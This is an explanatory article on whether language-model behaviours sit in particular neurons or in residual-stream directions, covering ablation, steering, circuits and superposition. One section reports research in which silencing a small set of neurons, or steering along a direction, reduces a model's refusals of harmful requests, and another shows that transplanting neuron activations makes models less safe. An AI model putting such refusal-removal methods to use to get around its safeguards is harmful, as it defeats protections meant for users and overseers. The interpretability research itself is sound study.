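# Do learned behaviours in language models sit in particular neurons or in a direction? What ablation, patching and probing show

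## How a behaviour can be a direction, and what ablation removes

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During training it acquires behaviours that nobody programmed, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, continuing an insulting text with more insults, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace such behaviours to computations inside the network. They can weaken or strengthen some behaviours by changing a single quantity, the position of the network's internal activity along one direction. They disagree about whether that quantity comes from a few identifiable neurons or from thousands of small contributions that matter only in sum. The answer matters for model editing and safety interventions, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani,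 2026) counts among the applications that assume a model has separable parts.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it, so that the vector at every token position is a running total, the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the total after layer i is

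r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" the stream's vector by applying a linear map to it and "writes" by adding another vector to it. Whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

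An attention block consists of several attention heads running in parallel. Each head moves information from one token position to another and adds its own result to the stream, independently of the other heads. An MLP block works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons of this debate. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write its output as a sum with one term per neuron:

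MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x).

Here x is the block's input vector, kᵢ is the input pattern that neuron i responds to, and σ is a nonlinear function. The number mᵢ is the neuron's activation, and vᵢ is its value vector, which stays fixed after training. A neuron can therefore write only along one line, and the input determines how much it writes. Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral use gated MLPs, which compute the activation differently, but the output is still a sum of activations times value vectors.

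An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' value vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. Li and Subramani's models, which have two to four billion parameters, contain between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each. Almost any direction will overlap slightly with a great many of these neurons' value vectors, which is one reason the number of neurons behind a direction is hard to determine from the weights.

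### Finding a direction and intervening on it

A direction, in this context, is a vector d of length one in the residual stream. The projection h·d measures how far an activation h lies along it. The commonest way to find a direction for a behaviour is to subtract averages. The researcher runs the model on prompts that bring the behaviour out and on prompts that do not, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and computes

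d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two mean activations. What the two sets share cancels, at least on average. What differs between them remains, including differences that have nothing to do with the behaviour, so the choice of prompts matters a good deal. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) takes the mean difference between activations on sycophantic and on honest answers to two-choice questions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares a model's responses under a prompt that calls for a trait and under an opposite prompt, and filters the responses first, because the subtraction otherwise fails to recover a meaningful direction.

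Other methods often find nearly the same direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used five methods to look for the direction in GPT-2 small that separates positive from negative words in template movie reviews. The cosine similarity between any two of the five directions (1 for identical, 0 for perpendicular) ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Their similarity to a random direction never exceeded 0.03. The mean difference and the direction from a trained classifier had a similarity of 0.99.

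A direction that separates two sets of prompts may still play no part in what the model does, and the way to find out is to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αd.

A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α away from it. Directional ablation instead removes whatever component is present:

h′ = h − (h·d)d.

Since d has length one, the new projection h′·d is exactly zero, and everything perpendicular to d is unchanged. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of truthfulness, applies this subtraction at every layer and every token position. If it were applied only once, later layers could write the component back. The operation removes no neurons, but later neurons may have different activations because their input has changed.

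Jalal-Kamali's *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used both interventions on one behaviour, asking a clarifying question instead of answering. A Llama model did this on 42 of 100 requests with a mildly objectionable framing, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Jalal-Kamali computed the mean-difference direction on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. Steering towards the behaviour raised its rate from 40% to 86%, and steering away from it reduced the rate to zero. Directional ablation cut the count from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 with the halves swapped. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, even though it changed the wording of most responses. This is good evidence that the direction matters for this behaviour in this model, but one direction does not account for the 9 and 5 cases that remained after ablation.

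### Removing neurons instead

Neuron ablation works on the other side of the output matrix. The researcher picks certain neurons and replaces their activations mᵢ, leaving the value vectors and the rest of the network alone. The replacement can take three common forms:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some dataset.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value that the neuron takes on a different input.

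Zero is the simplest choice, but a somewhat arbitrary one. If a neuron's activation normally stays around some other value, setting it to zero can put the network in a state unlike any it met in training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation for this reason. It adds that, unlike zero ablation, they delete only the information that varies across the dataset. If a neuron makes fluent English more likely on every prompt, mean ablation keeps that effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation, repeated over many samples, averages the effects of many different activations. In a nonlinear network, the two methods can give different results.

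How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two on the units most involved in grammar. In five models, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher, but the correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models are very close to zero, so setting a unit to its average is nearly the same as setting it to zero. GPT-2's averages often differ from zero.

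A small invented example shows how neuron ablation and directional ablation come apart. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the behaviour's direction is d = (1, 0), and three neurons do all the writing:

| Neuron | Activation | Value vector | What it writes | Contribution along d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | (1, −1) | (3, −3) | 3 |

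A neuron's contribution is its activation times the projection of its value vector onto d. The stream holds the sum, (7, 1), and its projection onto d is 7. The available operations then give:

| Operation | Residual stream | Projection onto d |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablate neuron 1 | (5, 1) | 5 |
| Zero-ablate neuron 2 | (5, −3) | 5 |
| Zero-ablate neuron 3 | (4, 4) | 4 |
| Zero-ablate all three | (0, 0) | 0 |
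| Directional ablation | (0, 1) | 0 |

Neuron 1 points exactly along d, yet deleting it removes only 2 of the 7 units. Deleting neuron 2 also removes 2 units, but it shifts the second coordinate from 1 to −3, which could disturb an unrelated behaviour that depends on that coordinate. Directional ablation sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged, while all three neurons stay active. No combination of neuron deletions gives the same result. Mean ablation of neuron 1 would remove even less than deleting it. If the neuron's average activation is 0.5, replacing 1 with 0.5 lowers the projection from 7 to 6.

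Steering with α = −7 also gives (0, 1) on this input. But on an input with a projection of 3, the same steering would change the projection to −4, while directional ablation would set it to zero.

The two kinds of deletion can also have the same result. If neuron 1 fired at 3.5 and the other two were silent, the stream would be (7, 0), and deleting either neuron 1 or the direction would leave (0, 0).

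### Necessity and sufficiency

*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* distinguishes two standard tests in neuroscience, blockade and mimicry. In blockade, researchers interrupt a process, and if this also interrupts the phenomenon, the process is necessary for it. In mimicry, they produce the process artificially, and if this recreates the phenomenon, the process is sufficient for it. Ablating neurons or a direction tests necessity, and steering tests sufficiency.

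"Sufficient" has a stricter meaning in work on circuits, the small subsets of components that researchers think are responsible for a behaviour. Li and Subramani call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with the rest of the network disabled. Steering shows only that adding more of d is enough to trigger the behaviour in an otherwise intact network.

Necessity needs a control, because removing any large set of parts does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore ablate a random set of the same size and type as well, and define

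necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

The control can considerably change how we interpret a result. In the grammar study, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but doing the same to randomly chosen units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop was not specific to grammar.

Necessity and sufficiency both come in degrees. When Tigges and colleagues ablated their sentiment direction in a review-classification task, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, so the direction is largely necessary for that task. A component that contributes to a behaviour can still fail the test of necessity if several components each suffice, because removing one then changes little.

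### Why neurons have natural coordinates and the residual stream mostly does not

It makes sense to ask which neurons carry a behaviour, but not which coordinates of the residual stream do, because the architecture singles out the neurons as a coordinate system, or privileged basis. The nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. For example, if σ turns negative numbers into zero and two neurons have inputs (3, −2), the result is (3, 0). If one first rotates the pair by 45 degrees, both numbers become positive, σ leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −2).

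In the residual stream, by contrast, every layer reads and writes through linear maps. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that one could rotate the whole stream, and the matrices around it to compensate, without changing the model's behaviour. A direction in the stream is therefore as valid a unit of analysis as a single coordinate. Consistent with this, Tigges and colleagues found that their sentiment directions spread over many coordinates. Within MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the same blocks' outputs, taken after the output matrix.

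In practice the residual coordinates are not entirely arbitrary, since some take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and found that these models performed as well as the ordinary one but had no extreme values in the stream. They provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each parameter's update separately and so depends on the axes.

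Later work supports this. In an experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a general rotation of the axes changed the matrix that Adam learned by about a third of its size, but changed the result of plain gradient descent only by rounding error. *S2D* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that the extreme magnitudes are mostly by-products of optimisation that the model does not need. Training thus makes certain axes slightly special in the residual stream, and the model's design makes the neuron axes much more so. Neither fact guarantees that a given behaviour will line up with single neurons.

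### An older form of the question

In the 1920s, the psychologist Karl Lashley investigated a similar question in rats. He trained them in mazes, destroyed parts of their cortex, and tested what they remembered. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* (Gruevska, 2022) describes an experiment in which 19 rats had lost between 14 and 50% of the cortex, and the amount of tissue lost mattered more than its location. Lashley drew two principles from this work. The first, mass action, holds that the rate at which an injured animal forms some habits is "directly proportional to the extent of injury and independent of the ..." (quoted in Liggieri, 2026, *The Influence of “Background Theories”*). The second, equipotentiality, holds that any area of the cortex can serve learning and memory as well as any other. The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated the experiment and objected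 in 1932 that the lesions were too crude to support either side, because the rat brain is small and the heat of the cautery could kill neighbouring cells without leaving a visible trace. Much later, neuroscientists learned to tag the cells that were active during learning. The review *Engram neurons* reports that silencing those cells disrupts the corresponding memory but leaves the ability to learn intact. Lashley therefore failed to locate memory partly because his lesions did not target the cells involved in a particular memory.

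Buytendijk's difficulty does not arise in a network. An experimenter can set one neuron's activation to an exact value without changing anything else, restore it afterwards, and run the same input again. Ablations are also easy to repeat thousands of times, whereas no laboratory could make thousands of separate, reversible lesions in one animal. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons most important for each of 46 tasks and tested how replacing their activations affected every other task, 2,070 pairs in all, in each of six models. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 2.5% when they did not. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results. Interpretation is still a problem, because the experimenter has to choose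 the right parts to ablate.

### The two accounts

On the anatomical account, a small, identifiable set of neurons or other components produces a behaviour, and the direction appears in the residual stream because those components write it there. If so, deleting the neurons whose value vectors align most closely with the direction should remove most of the behaviour.

On the geometric account, a behaviour depends on a direction or subspace, regardless of which components write to it. Deleting the neurons best aligned with that direction should then remove only their share of the projection, which may be small, while directional ablation should have a large effect.

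The neuron and direction accounts can both be true, because a few neurons may write nearly all of a direction, as in the variant of the example where only neuron 1 fires. A weak result from ablating neurons is also not automatically evidence for the direction account. Other components may be redundant with the deleted neurons, or later layers may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. The experiment may also have ablated the wrong neurons. Alignment measures only a neuron's value vector, not its activation, so the best-aligned neurons may not contribute the most. In the example, neuron 1 aligns perfectly with d, but neuron 3 writes more of it.

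## The case that identifiable neurons carry a behaviour

The argument for neurons starts from their status as a privileged basis. The model itself computes each neuron's activation, whereas researchers calculate a direction afterwards from prompts they choose. If a small set of neurons controls a behaviour, researchers can explain it by listing those neurons, and anyone can test the explanation by ablating them.

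For some time the best evidence pointed the other way. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Here vᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength (zero for most features on any given input), b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the dictionary misses. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. Since an SAE feature is a direction, these results favoured the geometric account.

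Arora and colleagues dispute the conclusion and object to dictionaries in general. A dictionary only approximates the model. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the error term held 1 to 15% of the variance, and deleting the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Features can also split into several or absorb parts of one another, and following a model through training requires further dictionary training along the way. Neurons avoid these problems because their activations times their value vectors add up exactly to the block's output. That sum can still have thousands of terms that matter, though, so the argument depends on how many neurons a behaviour needs.

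### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues counted the neurons involved in subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, using the same grammar benchmark. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each prompt has a partner whose subject is singular instead of plural, or vice versa. The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on m, using 300 pairs of prompts, and then tested the top k as a circuit on 40 new pairs.

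Two quantities describe how good a circuit C is:

Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every candidate neuron at its average activation. For m(C), the circuit's neurons keep their own activations and all other candidate neurons are set to their averages. For m(M∖C), only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every candidate neuron at its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient in the strict sense, and completeness measures whether it is necessary.

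About 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's total, came close to perfect on both. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because the same neuron at two token positions counts twice. In two Gemma 2 models, neuron circuits were again about as small as circuits of SAE features. Some of the Llama neurons have an obvious role. One responds to plurals in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs" and plural Russian adjectives. Another responds just before forms of the verb "to be". Others have automatically generated descriptions that seem unrelated to grammar, such as one about production processes in chemistry.

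The count covers only MLP neurons. Attention heads stay intact in every condition, and information about the subject's number still has to reach the position where the model predicts the verb. The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

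### Why the earlier count was so much higher

Part of the disagreement is about what a neuron is. Marks and colleagues apply the word to any coordinate of the model's activations, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Their definition therefore includes the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which come after the output matrix. Arora and colleagues found a hundredfold difference in circuit size between measuring before that matrix and measuring after it.

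Suppose a residual stream has four dimensions and a neuron's value vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Before the output matrix, the neuron's effect is one number. After it, the effect is spread equally over four coordinates, so a circuit made of coordinates has to include all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, and every output coordinate mixes contributions from 14,336 neurons. The attribution scores that Arora and colleagues computed fit this explanation. Scores for neuron activations varied widely, with a few very large values, so a small number of top-scoring neurons captured much of the total effect.

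However, the comparison is not evidence against the geometric account, because it compares neurons with the coordinates of the output rather than with directions. A researcher looking for a single direction in the output could choose (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and would need only one unit.

The method of ranking neurons also changed the verdict. To measure a neuron's influence exactly, one would copy its activation from the partner prompt, run the model again and record the change in m, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers therefore estimate the influence from gradients, that is, from how fast m changes when the activation changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, the method of Marks and colleagues, moves a neuron's activation in n steps from its value v′ on the partner prompt to its value v on the original one, and averages the gradients along the way:

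IG = Δv · (1/n) Σₖ ∂m/∂v, taken at v′ + (k/n)Δv, where Δv = v − v′.

With ten steps, this takes ten backward passes through the network, and the estimates tend to be noisy in deep models. RelP (relevance patching) needs one:

RelP = Δv · ∂m*/∂v.

The asterisk means that the gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model, in which every nonlinear operation multiplies its input by a constant set by the current input. For example, SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama's MLP blocks, multiplies x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = −2, σ(x) is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. The ordinary gradient there is −0.09, and multiplying it by x gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. RelP holds σ(x) at 0.12 and gets 0.12 × (−2) = −0.24, the actual output. Averaging over many steps would also correct this error, but ten steps through dozens of layers leave much of it. RelP also corrects for gated MLPs,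 which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. A simple gradient calculation counts their product twice, so RelP halves it.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared such estimates with the true effects of copying activations, using sentences where the model has to work out who receives an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects. Attribution patching, which uses one ordinary gradient, had a correlation of 0.006, no better than guessing. A poor ranking makes a behaviour look more distributed than it is, because irrelevant neurons rank high and the circuit has to include them to capture all the important ones.

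Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits somewhat larger than SAE circuits when they used Integrated Gradients, but RelP removed this difference. A better ranking alone was not enough. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to agreement in Pythia-70M, following the set-up of Marks and colleagues, and still needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half the performance. The place of measurement probably mattered more than the ranking method. Neither study tried both changes together on Pythia-70M, however, so the model may account for some of the effect.

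### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also examined a less narrow task than agreement, which has only two possible answers. They used questions that take two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers traced this question with RelP and found 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: the concept of a capital, the concept of a state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work on a different model had found the same six categories with a learned dictionary.

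They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, so these neurons seem to supply the intermediate step. Rescaling five of the six groups changed the answer in a way that matched the group's supposed role. On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

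That one neuron's influence is hard to reconcile with the idea that only thousands of small contributions matter. The six groups are weaker evidence, because the researchers selected the neurons by hand and chose the scaling factor for each group separately. Activations at four times their normal size, or with the sign reversed, may also be far from any that occur in ordinary use.

### Eighteen neurons and a one-dimensional channel

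Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, extended the grammar result to include attention. They reduced the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plurals. The head moves the information to the position where the model predicts the verb. The other eight neurons affect the choice of verb form there, and some of them work against the correct form.

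The study measures the agreement gap, the difference in log probability between the right and the wrong verb. In the intact model the gap averaged 3.48. Setting the 18 neurons and the head to their average activations reduced it to 0.76, so the circuit is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78% necessary. To test sufficiency, the researchers gave the circuit its activations from the partner sentence, in which the subject's number is switched. A complete switch would have moved the gap from +3.48 to −3.48. The gap moved to −2.29, or 83% of the way. The researchers identified the circuit using sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", but its necessity was still between 67 and 86% on relative clauses, simple sentences and examples from Wikipedia.

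Arora and colleagues suggest that the newer, gated MLPs encourage sparse neurons. Pythia has sparse neurons even though its MLPs have no gates, so gating cannot be a requirement.

Yao and colleagues then trained a search for the part of the attention head's 256-dimensional output that affects agreement. One dimension had as much effect as the entire head. Setting it to its average gave a necessity of 71%, against 67% for the whole head, while doing the same to the other 255 dimensions slightly strengthened agreement. In this model, ten neurons write the subject's number, a single direction carries it, and eight neurons read it out, so the neuron and direction accounts each correctly describe a different part of the same mechanism.

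The researchers do not present these parts as the complete mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They added a few neurons to the candidates by hand and left out the first layer's MLP at the subject because ablating it damaged the model in general. The circuit also failed on sentences with an added adverb.

### Silencing 0.1% of activations to reduce refusal

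Most behaviours that developers care about extend over whole responses, unlike a verb form, which shows up in one token. Researchers have identified candidate neurons for hallucination, the H-Neurons, and for refusal, in which a model declines harmful requests. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) introduced contrastive neuron attribution, which selects neurons by comparing their activations on two sets of prompts. They applied it to eight instruct models (models further trained to follow instructions) from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In every model, silencing 0.1% of MLP activations reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests by 36% to 98%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within one point of its normal level.

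Steering along a direction in the residual stream did more damage than silencing neurons. At full strength, it made the text highly repetitive in six of the eight models and brought MMLU accuracy close to zero. At moderate strengths, however, it reduced refusals about as much as silencing did. The study did not test directional ablation, which would have been a fairer comparison because, like silencing neurons, it only removes something.

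The size of the effect on refusal is uncertain. The 36% to 98% figures come from a keyword classifier, and a response can lack the usual refusal phrases and still be useless to the person who asked. The classifier also overcounted refusals in two models, where it counted garbled text from strong steering as refusals and gave refusal rates of 98% and 100%. When another language model graded the responses against a rubric, the scores moved towards compliance by only 6% on average for Llama and 31% for Qwen. Even by the keyword count, one model refused 58 of the 100 requests. Herring and colleagues also report no control with an equal number of random neurons, although the stable MMLU scores make general damage an unlikely explanation.

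Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, a summary from the group behind the method, reports that amplifying these neurons makes the text worse. If they controlled only refusal, amplifying them should only produce more refusals. The summary calls the difference between the effects of amplifying and silencing them an open question.

In the eight matching base models, which have had no instruction training, the same procedure again found neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, but changing their activations altered only the topic or wording of the output. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing structure into a gate for refusal. The comparison is imperfect because base models seldom refuse, which leaves few refusals for silencing to remove. In the base model that refused most often, silencing did lower the refusal rate, from 35% to 21%. Amplification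 is the better test, and it never made a base model refuse.

In the two pairs of models that the researchers examined closely, the base and instruct versions also had mostly different refusal neurons, sharing 8.5% in one pair and 14% in the other. These neurons are distributed similarly across the network in both versions, but the function has largely moved to different neurons.

Earlier work had found that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal, and Herring and colleagues write that this direction "decomposes" into their sparse set of neurons. To show that, they would have had to measure the activation's projection onto the direction before and after silencing the neurons. A large drop would mean the neurons write the direction. If the projection hardly changed while refusals fell, the neurons would more likely be reading the direction and passing its effect to the output.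 They report no such measurement, so their results fit either possibility.

### Whether 5% of neurons is a small set

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identifies "safety neurons" in Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, which make up about 5% of all neurons. To test whether these neurons were sufficient for safe behaviour, the researchers copied their activations from a safety-trained model into a version without that training. This restored over 90% of the safety performance, while copying the activations of random neurons had no comparable effect. The sets of safety neurons found in five training runs with different random seeds overlapped by more than 95%.

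In models of this size, five per cent of the neurons is well over 15,000, while the residual stream of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions. With several times as many value vectors as dimensions, a set of neurons can in principle write any direction, so its success does not favour the view that the behaviour sits in particular neurons over the view that it sits in a direction. This argument does not apply to the 200 neurons for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, because they are far fewer than the dimensions of the stream.

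The neurons are not specific to safety either. About 15,000 of them also appeared in the set for helpfulness. When the researchers gave these shared neurons the activations of a model trained for helpfulness, the safety-trained model became more helpful and less safe in all three model families. The top safety neurons also promote tokens with no evident connection to safety, including conjunctions, closing brackets and words for food.

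The training method may have produced part of the pattern. The researchers used a technique that can only rescale MLP activations, so whatever the models learned had to appear as a change in neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, and *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* acknowledges that the effect of such fine-tuning on safety neurons is unknown.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, detected safety neurons with a different method and got a figure of less than 1%. If the influence of neurons declines gradually, the figures should differ, because each method sets its cutoff at a different point. On present evidence, the 5% is better described as a sizeable minority of the network that safety training acts on than as the location of safety behaviour.

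### Ablations that should have worked

The account also has to explain why intervening on well-chosen neurons sometimes changes little. One example comes from the Dallas circuit, which is part of the best evidence for the account. The circuit's "state" group consisted of six neurons with high attribution scores and fitting descriptions, but no scaling factor that Arora and colleagues tried changed the model's top answer. For toxicity, Yang and colleagues found that the most plainly toxic neurons account for only part of what training changes.

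Defenders of the account can reply that the set was incomplete, as with the second attention head in Pythia-1b, that the replacement value was a bad choice, or that self-repair made up for the loss. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, guards against the last two problems by using mean instead of zero ablation and repeating the search to expose backup neurons.

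Each of these things does happen in networks, but together they could explain away almost any failure. If researchers respond to every disappointing ablation by adding more neurons to the list, the list may eventually stop being small, and the neuron account will no longer be distinct from the geometric one. To keep the account testable, researchers have to specify the neurons in advance and predict how much of the behaviour will disappear when they are ablated.

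## The case that a direction carries it, whichever neurons write it

Defenders of the geometric account don't see an incomplete list of neurons as a problem, because they never expected a list to explain the behaviour. Later parts of the network receive only the residual stream, which is a sum, and many different sets of terms give the same sum.

### What a later layer reads

In the three-neuron example above, a later neuron with the input pattern d = (1, 0) receives 7. It would also receive 7 if only neuron 1 fired, at 3.5, or if only neuron 2 fired, at 7. Its response is the same in all three cases. The neurons writing along d could therefore differ from prompt to prompt, or between two trained copies of a model, and the behaviour would stay the same as long as the projection did.

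*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why networks represent features (properties of the input, such as a plural subject) as directions. One is that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, so that the feature consistently excites or inhibits that neuron. A nonlinear code would take additional layers to read.

The argument shows only that different neurons can write along d. It also assumes that the neuron reading d has an input pattern exactly parallel to d, which few neurons have. If neuron 2 fired at 7, it would add 14 units to the second coordinate, which other neurons might read. One set of neurons can replace another only if such side effects do not matter.

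### More features than dimensions

The account also draws on how much a model has to represent. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, Llama 3.1 8B could represent only 4,096 features in its residual stream, far fewer than there are tokens in its vocabulary. Superposition avoids this limit by letting the directions overlap slightly, so the model can represent more features than it has dimensions.

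A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Two random vectors of length one have coordinates of about 1/√n in size, so each of the n products in their dot product is about 1/n, with a random sign. The signs mostly cancel, so the products add up to roughly √n × 1/n = 1/√n. This sum is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is therefore typically about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. Jalal-Kamali reports a cosine of 0.01 for a random control direction in a stream of 8,192 dimensions, where 1/√n is 0.011.

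Careful packing cannot do much better. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite a bound for ν vectors of length one in m dimensions:

largest overlap ≥ √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))).

When ν is much larger than m, the right-hand side approaches 1/√m.

The overlaps have a cost, called interference: when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this cost in small networks that squeeze a list of features f into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the network as

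x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where x is the compressed vector, W holds one direction per feature, b is a constant for each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In one experiment, five features had to share two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it kept four, in two opposing pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

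The pentagon arrangement works if features are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding −0.31 to each reading and applying ReLU removes the interference, leaving 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their readings are only 0.19 each, while the reading for feature 2, which is inactive, is 0.62. The same operation then leaves a nonzero reading only for feature 2.

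The same packing can happen among the neurons of an MLP block. If features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron. Each feature gets a direction in the space of neuron activations instead, and most directions have small components along many neurons. Suppose a feature spreads evenly over 100 neurons. Its unit vector then has a component of 0.1 on each neuron, and ablating one of them lowers the feature's reading by 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The ablation also disturbs the other features that use that neuron.

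Elhage and colleagues left open in 2022 that some neurons are meaningful. They described two opposing pressures, with the nonlinearity encouraging features to line up with neurons and superposition pushing them away. They also warned that it was very unclear how far results from toy networks would apply to real ones. The 200-neuron agreement circuit in Llama is compatible with this account, since the pressure to line up with neurons may have been stronger there.

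Liu and colleagues later trained toy networks in which they could adjust the amount of superposition. When a network represented all features with some overlap, its error was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, because squared overlaps shrink at that rate. Four families of open language models showed the same relationship. This is good evidence that real models overlap their representations, at least those of tokens. It doesn't settle the dispute about neurons, because how directions share the residual stream is a separate question from how many neurons write each one.

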